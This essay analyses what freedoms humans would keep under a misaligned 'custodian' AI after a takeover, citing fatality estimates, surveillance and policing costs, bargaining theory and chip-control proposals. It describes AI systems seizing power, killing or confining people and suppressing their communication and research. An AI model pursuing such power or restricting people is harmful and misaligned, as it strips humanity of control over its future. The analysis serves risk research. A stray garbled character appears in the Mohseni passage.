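# Security Risk, Not Material Cost, as the Limit on Human Freedom Under a Custodian AI

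## Being kept alive by an AI is not the same as being free

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of human civilisation against the wishes of the people who built them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, usually ask first whether humanity would survive a takeover, and several think it might. People would then live, perhaps for a very long time, under a ruler they did not choose and could not remove. What that ruler let them do would depend little on the cost of feeding and housing them.

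### How an AI could come to rule

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The fault can be trivial, as when a chatbot flatters its users, but it becomes dangerous in systems that can plan and act on a large scale. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, based the argument for this danger on two premises. The first is that superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that carry out their own plans and far outperform humans at almost every cognitive task, may become able to disempower humanity permanently. The second is that they may be motivated to do so, because power helps with a very wide range of goals. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. An AI could have it without hating people, but whether it does depends partly on its goals. Someone who wants a cup of coffee in the next five minutes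 gains nothing by running for president, and an AI with similarly modest, short-term goals would have no use for world power.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) defines takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, other than through bargains with humans that the AIs largely keep. The definition excludes AIs that obey a human faction, such as a dictator's loyal machine army. A custodian AI is a misaligned AI, or several acting together, that has taken over in this sense and keeps humans alive under its rule.

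Some well-placed researchers no longer consider an AI takeover a remote possibility. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He warned that these figures convey a rough sense of scale and do not come from a model. Two months later, he gave a higher figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the chance of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within a year now looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

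Public discussion of such numbers tends to focus on deaths. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But extinction is only one of the outcomes researchers fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separately lists permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. This can happen even if people stay alive and prosper. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also counts the loss of control over humanity's future as a catastrophe in its own right.

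These definitions concern humanity's collective power, which by definition is gone under a custodian AI, but they don't settle how much liberty individuals have. Many people in history had no say in who ruled them but could still talk, travel and marry more or less as they pleased. Others, under equally unaccountable rulers, needed official permission to do any of these things.

### Why a ruler with no need of people might spare them

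Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans by using them to cool factories and data centres, or break down the biosphere for energy and materials.

Two kinds of motive could prevent this. The AI might care about people slightly, as an accident of how its developers trained it. Or some other power that cares about humans might give the AI an incentive to keep them alive. That incentive would have to come from an exotic source, such as an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In a later discussion of the notes, Greenblatt gave a probability of about 35% that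 AIs would care enough in their own right to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Greenblatt put the probability that trade would give them an incentive to spend that much at about 75%, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers them more for a different outcome.

A more familiar motive is profit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe, and considers a series of cases in which humanity's position is weaker each time. In the bleakest, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. A ruler that lives off what its subjects produce has some reason to leave them enough freedom to produce it, but a custodian that keeps people out of faint goodwill, or for a distant buyer, lacks that reason.

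Greenblatt's overall guess, conditional on takeover, is that about 50% of the people then living die in expectation, with a 25% chance of outright extinction. The expected share is an average over very different futures, in some of which almost nobody dies. Three causes feed into it:

- Industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people with a probability of about 25% and everyone with a probability of about 15%.
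- An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, adds perhaps a 4% chance of extinction.
- The struggle for power itself kills about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction, in the futures where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.

Together these give roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction. In the remaining three quarters of cases, about 35% of people die, which accounts for the other half of the total. Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and later became somewhat more pessimistic, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. All of these estimates are one careful person's judgement and have no data behind them.

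Others disagree. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because humans would fight back if industry were killing them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that an AI would care even slightly about humans, and argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making it do so is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI deciding what to do with that galaxy will probably find something it likes better than people. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and who would not devote 1% of the basket to apples. Greenblatt answered that some kinds of caring do work as a willingness to give up a small share,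 however else that share could be used. For example, most humans would not exterminate a weaker alien species to gain one more galaxy. I know of no way to settle this by argument alone, because it depends on how motives are structured in minds that nobody has built yet.

Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them adore it, since they never agreed to become someone else. Survivors therefore still have their own minds, but the count doesn't cover anything else about their lives. A person who spends the rest of their life in a sealed shelter is a survivor, and Greenblatt mentions such a shelter as one way a barely motivated AI could keep people alive while it destroys the biosphere outside.

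### What people would cost

Material cost is the share of its resources that a custodian gives up to provide people with something. For bare survival, that share is tiny. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is itself only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

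For an AI that plans to expand into space, the larger loss comes from delay, because galaxies it could reach today move out of range as the universe expands. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth as a habitable planet would require more, but still probably less than one billionth of the resources that the AIs would eventually command. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital emulations of their brains, might require about a trillionth. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth in extra resources by killing everyone. He put a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year, far less than human societies spend on preserving nature or on honouring gods that most outsiders do not believe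 in.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping humans alive would take very few of an AI's resources, but they deny that this means it would do so. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they do not buy it. An AI would likewise need a reason to spend even a negligible amount of resources on humans.

That is a good reply to anyone who infers that people would survive just because keeping them alive takes few resources. It applies differently once a custodian has a reason to keep people alive and has committed the resources. Feeding people takes continuing effort, but the custodian can let two neighbours talk without doing anything, and would need guards or monitors to stop them. A generous standard of living wouldn't add much to the resources needed. Americans use energy at a rate of roughly 10 kilowatts each, counting everything from heating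 to air travel. Extending that to 8 billion people would take about one part in two thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If supporting people takes so little, what would limit their freedom?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity would need few resources to secure humanity's survival, along with whatever flourishing humanity's allotted resources allow. The argument holds only if the AI's advantage also covers any future dangers humanity might pose, so security remains a concern even when material cost does not.

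### Three reasons to restrict people

A custodian might restrict people to save resources, to protect them from themselves and each other, or to protect itself. The same rule can serve more than one of these purposes, but each purpose calls for different rules and would stop applying under different conditions.

Restrictions meant to save resources should fall on whatever uses a lot of them. They might cap the land or energy each person uses, or keep humans out of other solar systems. A custodian with very weak motives could go further and choose the shelter or the uploads over the living planet, and saving resources would then be enough by itself to end ordinary travel. The need to save resources can therefore limit freedom, but it gives no motive for censoring a letter or breaking up a meeting.

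Protective restrictions come from concern for people, or from something that resembles it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might separate humans so that they cannot kill each other, then grant each of them wishes within an energy budget, and all but the most cautious would ruin their minds or their lives. It might govern for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, or let humanity change but steer the change to suit its own odd tastes. In some of their examples, the AI restricts people too little. It might grant every wish without safeguards, and somebody wishes for the end of humanity. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first people to master that world become its permanent dictators.

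Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, because they expect no AI to get even this far. They argue that very few ways of caring a little about humans lead to good outcomes. The examples also support a narrower conclusion about liberty, that knowing a custodian wants people alive is very little help in predicting how it would treat them. In nearly every example, the AI spares people and tries in its own way to give them what they want, yet their freedom ranges from total licence to solitary confinement.

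None of those examples involves fear of humans. But a custodian that doesn't care how people live might still restrict them for its own safety. For instance, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. A freedom that takes almost no material resources to grant can therefore carry a high security risk, meaning the expected loss to the custodian from the extra danger that the freedom creates. Making people richer or kinder to each other would not remove these restrictions. They would end only if people became less able to threaten the custodian, or if it found another way to protect itself.

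People could live comfortably under such restrictions. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario in which two AI systems win a war against the humans who reject their rule. The survivors lead pleasant and entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to placate them. But they no longer have the power to investigate matters of national or international security, so they don't notice that their rulers are building a robot economy that can run without humans. Once it is complete, the rulers kill them. This story isn't evidence, but it shows how even a narrow restriction could leave people helpless.

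### The four freedoms at issue

Self-protection bears most directly on four freedoms, none of which uses many resources.

Freedom of communication is the ability to exchange information with any willing person on any subject, including technical ones such as how to build an AI. Freedom of assembly is the ability to gather with people one chooses, in person or at a distance, and to form lasting groups. It goes beyond communication because a group can make plans and divide up the work. Freedom of travel is the ability to go where one likes and to leave where one is, so a person confined to an island does not fully have it, even if the island is large and pleasant.

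Each of these can come in degrees. A custodian could allow all of them while keeping the power to withdraw them at any moment, and some philosophers would refuse to call that freedom. Privacy, the fourth, is the ability to keep some conversations, places and records hidden from others, including the custodian. It differs from the rest because a custodian could take it away without stopping anyone from doing anything, and people might not notice.

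## Why a custodian might fear the people it keeps

A custodian AI would have little to fear from a human army, because it already holds all effective power, out-thinks the soldiers and runs the factories. But people might build a rival AI, which might succeed where an army could not. They have shown that they can make something of the custodian's kind, since they built either the custodian itself or the systems that went on to build it.

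### Killing, watching and what each would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the threat from what people might build is one of several reasons to expect an AI with no concern for humans to kill them. If it let people live, it would have to make all its infrastructure robust against anything they might build, or watch everyone closely enough to catch every attempt, even as people worked to defeat the surveillance. Soares thinks killing everybody is easier than either.

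A custodian has some reason to keep people alive, which counts against killing them. It still faces the danger they pose, and restricting them is an obvious way to reduce it. Soares doesn't go on to predict such restrictions. In a later comment, Soares gives a low probability to a future in which humanity never leaves the solar system or gets beyond a low level of technology.

In a reply posted underneath, Christiano says that killing most humans might well be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but thinks the security problem is negligible for a very powerful one. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity much lower than one in a billion. If that is right, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than security.

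Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, suggested in the same discussion that a custodian could spend the money on several superintelligent AI police for every human, which would also run the local habitat and its machinery. They would cost little compared with the energy the humans' own bodies use. The custodian's society would have machines like this everywhere and would only need more copies. Shulman also disputed that survivors would have to live in confinement or with low technology, since an AI could avoid both at low cost.

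These positions conflict less than they seem to. Soares compares the effort of watching people with the effort of killing them, while Christiano and Shulman compare it with everything the AI owns. Watching people could easily be harder than killing them and still use a negligible share of a custodian's resources. Soares's comparison is decisive for an AI with no reason to spare anyone, but for a custodian it matters more whether watching people would take more resources than it is willing to use.

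They disagree about whether the precautions would work, and nobody has much evidence either way. Christiano does not derive the one-in-a-billion figure. An army of a billion soldiers could safely ignore an army of a hundred, but it is much less clear that an AI could safely ignore a small rival because it had a trillion times more compute. The rival might not need to match the custodian's resources if it found one flaw in software that the custodian runs everywhere.

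### The price of a freedom

None of the three puts the decision into a formula, but a simple inequality helps to keep the quantities apart. Suppose the custodian grants a freedom only if

w > m + e + pL

where each term except p is a share of everything the custodian has or expects to have:

- w is the most it would give up for people to have the freedom.
- m is the material cost of the freedom.
- e is the cost of policing it.
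- p is the probability, after any policing, that the freedom leads to serious harm to the custodian.
- L is the share of its future that the custodian would then lose.

The product pL is the expected security loss. Both e and p count only what the freedom adds, because a ban also requires policing and people living under one still pose a small risk. The inequality assumes that the custodian weights losses by their probabilities. A more cautious custodian would refuse freedoms more often.

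Suppose, using invented numbers, that the material cost m is 10⁻¹². This is a high estimate for a freedom like speech, since people who are already alive can talk using almost no extra resources. Suppose also that the freedom carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster in which the custodian would lose a tenth of its future. Without policing, the security cost is 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times the material cost. A custodian willing to give up at most 10⁻¹¹ for the freedom would refuse it, although it would have accepted ten times the material cost.

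If the custodian spends another trillionth on police who cut the risk to one in a trillion, the security cost falls to 10⁻¹³ and the total comes to 2.1 × 10⁻¹², so it now agrees. The table adds two more cases, and every case uses m = 10⁻¹² and w = 10⁻¹¹.

| Case | e | p | L | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Refuses |
| Effective policing | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | Grants |
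| Policing that only halves the risk | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Refuses |
| No policing, but less to lose | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | Grants |

If policing takes anywhere near as few resources as Shulman thinks, the answer depends far more on the residual risk than on those resources. In this example, the police have to bring p below 8 × 10⁻¹¹, about a twelfth of its original level. If policing took no resources at all, that limit would rise only to 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

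Taken at their limits, Christiano's figures describe a custodian that uses a trillionth of its resources and still faces a one-in-a-billion risk. If the risk is of losing a tenth of its future, the expected loss is a hundred times what it used. Christiano did say "much less" about both figures, and "seriously inconvenienced" probably means something milder than losing a tenth of everything. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that a powerful AI would have to kill people for its own safety, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI with only a very faint concern for people would leave them free.

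The requirement gets stricter the longer custody lasts, because p has to cover the whole period. If the custodian keeps people for the Sun's remaining 5 billion years or so, a total risk of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ allows a yearly risk of less than 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Over that many generations, a mathematician of Ramanujan's talent might work out the basics of an AI without a computer, and then find somewhere to run it that the police had overlooked. But once the custodian had spread to other stars, an uprising on Earth could take only a small part of what it owned, so L would shrink and most of the danger would fall in the early years.

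### Caring enough to spare people but not to trust them

The security argument applies only to an AI that cares about people enough to keep them alive but not enough to accept the risk of leaving them free.

The invented numbers give a rough idea of how wide that range is. They assume that keeping people alive under restrictions takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, and that the AI would spend as much on their freedom as on their survival. Without policing, every AI willing to spend between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources spares people but restricts them, which is a hundredfold range. Effective policing lowers the upper limit to 2.1 × 10⁻¹². The range is then only about twofold, so an AI would fall within it almost only by chance. Greenblatt's 35% estimate was for AIs that would spend more than a ten-billionth on human survival. If those AIs valued freedom as highly, nearly all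 of them would grant it even without policing.

In a disagreement with Greenblatt published in 2026, Levin raises a similar doubt about middle outcomes in general. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity and only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The other 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny remnant lives on in something like a zoo. Levin expects so little in the middle partly because defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can shield civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers.

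Levin puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%. That fits the other figures only if nearly all the futures with few deaths involve no takeover, so Levin gives almost no probability to a custodian that rules billions of living people.

That is a serious challenge to the idea of custody, but parts of it don't apply to a custodian. Levin's main argument is about people who see the catastrophe coming and fight. If control slipped away gradually, or so quickly that nobody could organise, there might be no war to escalate into extermination. The airliner comparison is also doubtful for a ruler that is already in charge, because a custodian could tighten or loosen its rules until it judged the danger acceptable, whereas nobody can adjust a crash halfway through. For instance, it could ban chip factories and leave conversation unrestricted. And since Levin counts the human zoo together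 with extinction, the estimate allows for severe restriction but implies that few people would be left to experience it.

The calculation of a narrow range also depends on the assumption, which may well be false, that an AI values people's freedom as much as their lives. Suppose it keeps humans because it expects to meet an alien civilisation that will pay for them. The aliens might want living humans but not care whether the humans can hold meetings. The AI would then have a good reason to keep people alive but none to let them assemble (w would be zero), so any security risk would be enough for it to ban meetings. For custodians like this, the middle range has no upper limit.

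Other motives would favour freedom. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that AIs trained on human culture may pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such AIs would have no wish to create humans if none existed, but they would want to leave existing humans alone. They might value non-interference even more than survival. So the range of freedom people have depends mostly on why the AI spares them, and much less on how strongly it feels about them.

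### Young custodians and old ones

Christiano's reply made an exception for weak AIs, which may find it hard to rule out a human threat without killing people. That exception could be large. A custodian in its first years might have few machines of its own and keep people who still remember how they built it. If a free population had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of overthrowing it even with policing, and it would then lose everything, the inequality implies that it would leave people free only if it valued their freedom at more than a ten-thousandth of its entire future. That is ten million times as much as the custodian in the worked example values it. If restricted people were nearly as dangerous as free ones, a weakly motivated AI might not keep them at all.

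But a young custodian would probably still need people. Mohseni (2026) models what that need is worth in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, runs from 0 if it can produce nothing without human help to 1 if human help adds nothing. The损 damage humans could do if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of what the AI could produce, is γ. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is 95% independent and people could destroy 2% of its output, the limit is 7%, so people who need 10% of the resources won't get it.

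Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, because robots replace workers and the damage people can do becomes small compared with a growing economy. The outlook for people's welfare therefore gets worse over time unless the AI cares about them. The effect on their freedom is less clear, because the power to do damage strengthens people's bargaining position but also gives a custodian a reason to restrict them. Mohseni's model treats that power as given, but a real custodian could try to reduce it by disarming people or keeping them apart.

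The most restrictive period might therefore come in between, when the custodian no longer needs people but is not yet safe from them. Before that, it has to let workers talk and move about so that they can do their work. Much later, it may be so far beyond them that they could do it little harm. A custodian with some concern for people could impose strict rules in the dangerous years and relax them afterwards. If it killed people, it could not give them more freedom later, so even a fairly nervous custodian has a reason to prefer restriction.

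Relaxation is far from certain, since a custodian's willingness to pay for human freedom could fall along with the danger. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs humans gives up more and more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves them as its capability grows. To leave people as well off as before AI, the weight it puts on their welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least

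κx / (κx + b)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, x is the share people need, and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. If people need a tenth of the resources, the minimum weight is about 0.14 when κ is 1 and 0.94 when κ is 100. The exact values depend on the units, as Mohseni points out, and the weight need not approach 1 if the AI's goals can be satisfied or if people's own productivity rises as fast as the AI's. But if an AI always has a use for more, a fixed amount of concern pays for less and less, and people become freer only if the danger falls faster than the custodian's willingness to accept it.

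### The case for being left alone

Some people expect a powerful AI to largely ignore humans. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett for the argument that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. A broader version starts from how species usually live together. Humans could wipe out a great many jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers mostly go somewhere else, and people rarely think about plankton at all. Greater capability makes both extermination and avoidance easier, so being able to exterminate another species is not in itself a reason to do it. Weaker parties also fight back and adapt, so a campaign against them takes more effort the longer it goes on.

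If this is right, people might keep all four freedoms because nobody wanted to take them away. Barnett's point is hard to rebut where humans have nothing the AI wants. Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing if negotiations failed, and would be no worse off than before AI. But an AI with open-ended goals would want the land, energy and materials people use, and could take them without hostility by outbidding everyone.

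The comparison with other species is less convincing on security. Jellyfish have never built anything that could threaten a town, let alone created a rival to humanity. People are dangerous to a custodian because of what they can make, and an AI that ignored them would leave them free to make it. If small groups can hit back with damage out of proportion to their numbers, a custodian has a reason to avoid war with them, but also a reason to stop them from organising.

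A better argument for indifference relies on the gap in resources. If a custodian had far more compute than people could ever assemble on Earth, it might not need to stop them from building computers, or even watch them closely, because it could defeat any AI they trained. This is the last case in the table, where the custodian grants the freedom without policing it because it risks so little. The argument fits a mature custodian far better than a young one, and it assumes that a vastly larger AI reliably beats a smaller one. Even then, people would keep this freedom only until the custodian noticed something that worried it.

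### When several AIs rule

So far the custodian has been a single ruler, but several AIs might share power, and they might not trust each other. Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about how much difference this would make to humans. One thought the AIs would divide the universe between them and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another replied that AIs could trade with humans too, and that it wasn't obvious why they should find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. A third pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that even members of a single conquistador expedition fought among themselves, yet to the people they conquered they were effectively one power.

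Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster gains AI society almost nothing, but it can win one AI a much larger share of resources at the others' expense. An AI in that position might be unable to accept even the slight delay that sparing people would cause.

Divided rulers would also have more to fear from human freedom. People on their own might have almost no chance of building a rival AI, but an ambitious ruler could supply them with chips and designs and help them hide. It could use them as saboteurs or as cover for its own work. The risk of a private meeting would then depend on who else might be taking part. If one lenient ruler let its humans build something dangerous, all the others would be at risk, so the most nervous would have a reason to demand strict rules everywhere.

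Competing rulers that wanted human help might bid for it by treating people better. In Mohseni's model, competition between AIs raises the share that humans get, but never above what human cooperation adds to production, and that contribution falls to zero as the AIs become independent of human help. Several human groups offering the same help would also undercut each other until each got no more than it would have without a deal. They could avoid this by bargaining together, but a ruler that feared people would want to prevent them from organising in this way.

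A different kind of competition, between AIs that leave some resources to humans and AIs that leave none, looks less worrying. Mohseni shows that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave nothing will displace the generous ones unless they are penalized enough. The expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost, must be at least as large as the share that generous AIs leave to people. If that share is only a trillionth, an expected penalty of a trillionth is enough.

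The rulers might also find ways to trust each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, lists some possibilities in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. AIs could use interpretability tools, which examine the inner workings of a neural network, to check that another AI intends to keep its word. They could also train a successor together, with the agreed terms built in. Rulers that trusted each other this much would have much less reason to worry that one of them was recruiting humans.

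### Why a promise would not help

If the custodian feared them, people might promise never to build a rival AI in exchange for keeping their freedoms. Both sides could prefer this deal to bans and policing, but the custodian would have no good reason to rely on the promise, even though many of the people making it would mean it.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this problem for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war destroys things, both sides would always prefer some peaceful division of the stakes to fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and the war would destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 40% of the original stakes from fighting and 50% from an equal split. Rational states may still fight because they can't trust each other to keep to the agreement. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like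 to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other the first time is killed.

The version that fits a custodian best involves a change in strength over time. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war is q₁ today and will rise to q₂ tomorrow. The growing state can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival therefore does better to attack now if

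δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that each state gives to the next period compared with this one, and c is the rival's cost of fighting, measured against the value of the whole prize for one period.

In this case, humanity is the growing state and the custodian is its rival. People have no chance of winning today, so q₁ is zero. If the custodian is patient, with δ at 0.99, and loses as much by suppressing people as the whole prize is worth for one period, the right-hand side is only 0.0001. The custodian then does better to suppress people now if freedom would raise their chance of winning from zero to just over one in ten thousand. The model exaggerates this incentive because Fearon's states care nothing for each other, while a custodian has some reason not to hurt people. But the result depends much more on patience than on hostility, and a machine that expects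 to exist for billions of years has strong reason to be patient.

In this model, neither side doubts the other's motives. A custodian could know that everyone alive was sincere and still refuse the deal, because it would later be dealing with people in a stronger position, whose wishes might have changed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar problem for the United States if it gained a decisive lead in AI and wanted to reassure other countries. Those countries might believe that its present intentions were harmless but doubt that those intentions would last once overwhelming power was within reach. A promise from humanity would be weaker than one from a government, because it would have to bind billions of people and their descendants, and one well-equipped group could break it for everyone.

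In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's theory to the reverse case, in which AIs are growing stronger and humanity can't trust them to keep to today's terms. Goldstein argues that a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves leaves no obvious room for compromise, because allowing even a little improvement also allows a small shift in power. A custodian would have the same difficulty with human AI research, since any research it allowed would leave people better placed to do more.

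Goldstein limits the theory to AIs with roughly human-level power. It doesn't apply to a far stronger AI, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. The commitment problem is therefore most serious for a young custodian, since an older one might not care what people promised. But the problem would return if people could ever build a rival of comparable strength.

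As long as it is the strongest party, a custodian could itself punish people who broke their word, provided it found out in time. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show why that condition matters in *Known Unknowns*. In their model of states that can choose to arm, peace holds if everyone can see who is arming, because the threat of attack is enough to deter arming. If a state can arm in secret, its opponents may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

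A custodian's raids and arrests would be extremely effective, so by the same reasoning it would often act against people who had done nothing. Promises from people would do little to change this. If the custodian can see everything that matters, it doesn't need promises, and if it can't, it has no way to tell whether people are keeping them. AIs may one day be able to inspect each other's intentions, but people have nothing comparable to offer. The nearest equivalent would be letting the custodian alter their minds, which is uncomfortably close to the rewiring that Greenblatt counts as death.

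However, Fearon notes that a state that is growing stronger can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength. European powers did something like this when they gained territory and let their rivals take some too. People under a custodian could give up the means of building a rival AI, and it would be far easier to check whether they had advanced chips than how they intended to use them.

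## Stopping people from building a rival AI: chips, research and knowledge

Some people who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence have already planned in some detail how people could check each other for advanced chips. Their proposals are the best available guide to what a custodian would have to control, but an imperfect one, because they are designed to preserve useful AI and to be acceptable to governments that distrust each other. A custodian could be much harsher. It would also be much better at detection, so it might get the same protection from fewer rules.

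### Two proposals for limiting AI

The stricter proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The treaty limits training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

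- The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that leading developers had already passed by 2025.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of older models, because anyone can already download many of them.

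The treaty would enforce these limits through chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia released in 2022, would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private owners. Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters. Inspectors and cameras would then monitor the chips continuously, and operators would have to declare what they were computing. If inspectors couldn't tell whether some chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off. A country could also request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. There could be up to 20 of these inspections a year in any one country.

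Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes much looser caps. No AI could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, a thousand times the MIRI limit, or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips, which could report their location, connect only to approved partners, or stop working when a licence ran out. Aguirre argues that because so few companies make the chips, this would not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", but concedes that the caps would have to tighten as hardware and algorithms improved. They might eventually cover single processors, or stop being useful.

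Both proposals allow for the limits to end. MIRI's might end after years of successful alignment research. A custodian would have no reason to relax its rules then, because a rival AI that reliably served humans would threaten it at least as much as one that didn't.

### What each control would take from ordinary life

A rival AI would need chips, electricity, data, algorithms, skilled people and time. Chips are the easiest of these to control without disturbing anyone. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC depends on etching machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on fast memory from three suppliers.

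How much else people lost would depend on which factories the custodian closed. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Closing the memory and packaging lines would therefore stop the production of AI chips and little else, while closing the advanced logic factories would also end the supply of new high-end phones and laptops.

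Electricity use is more helpful for finding large data centres than small ones. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so 10,000 of them need ten megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size, but that finding one with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Sixteen chips use no more power than a few electric cars charging at once. To find them by their electricity use, a custodian would have to meter every building and check every other heavy use of power, such as kilns.

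Training data is difficult to restrict because much of it is ordinary culture, such as books, newspapers and websites. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), finds it plausible that most recent gains in training efficiency came from better data. If so, a custodian might let people read whatever they liked but stop them from keeping large digital collections, which would end private archives and much historical and linguistic research. It might also limit its own conversations with people, because training a small model on a larger one's answers can take little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

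To control algorithms, the MIRI treaty must control research, which intrudes much more on people's lives. It restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Where it prohibits a line of research outright, countries must also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

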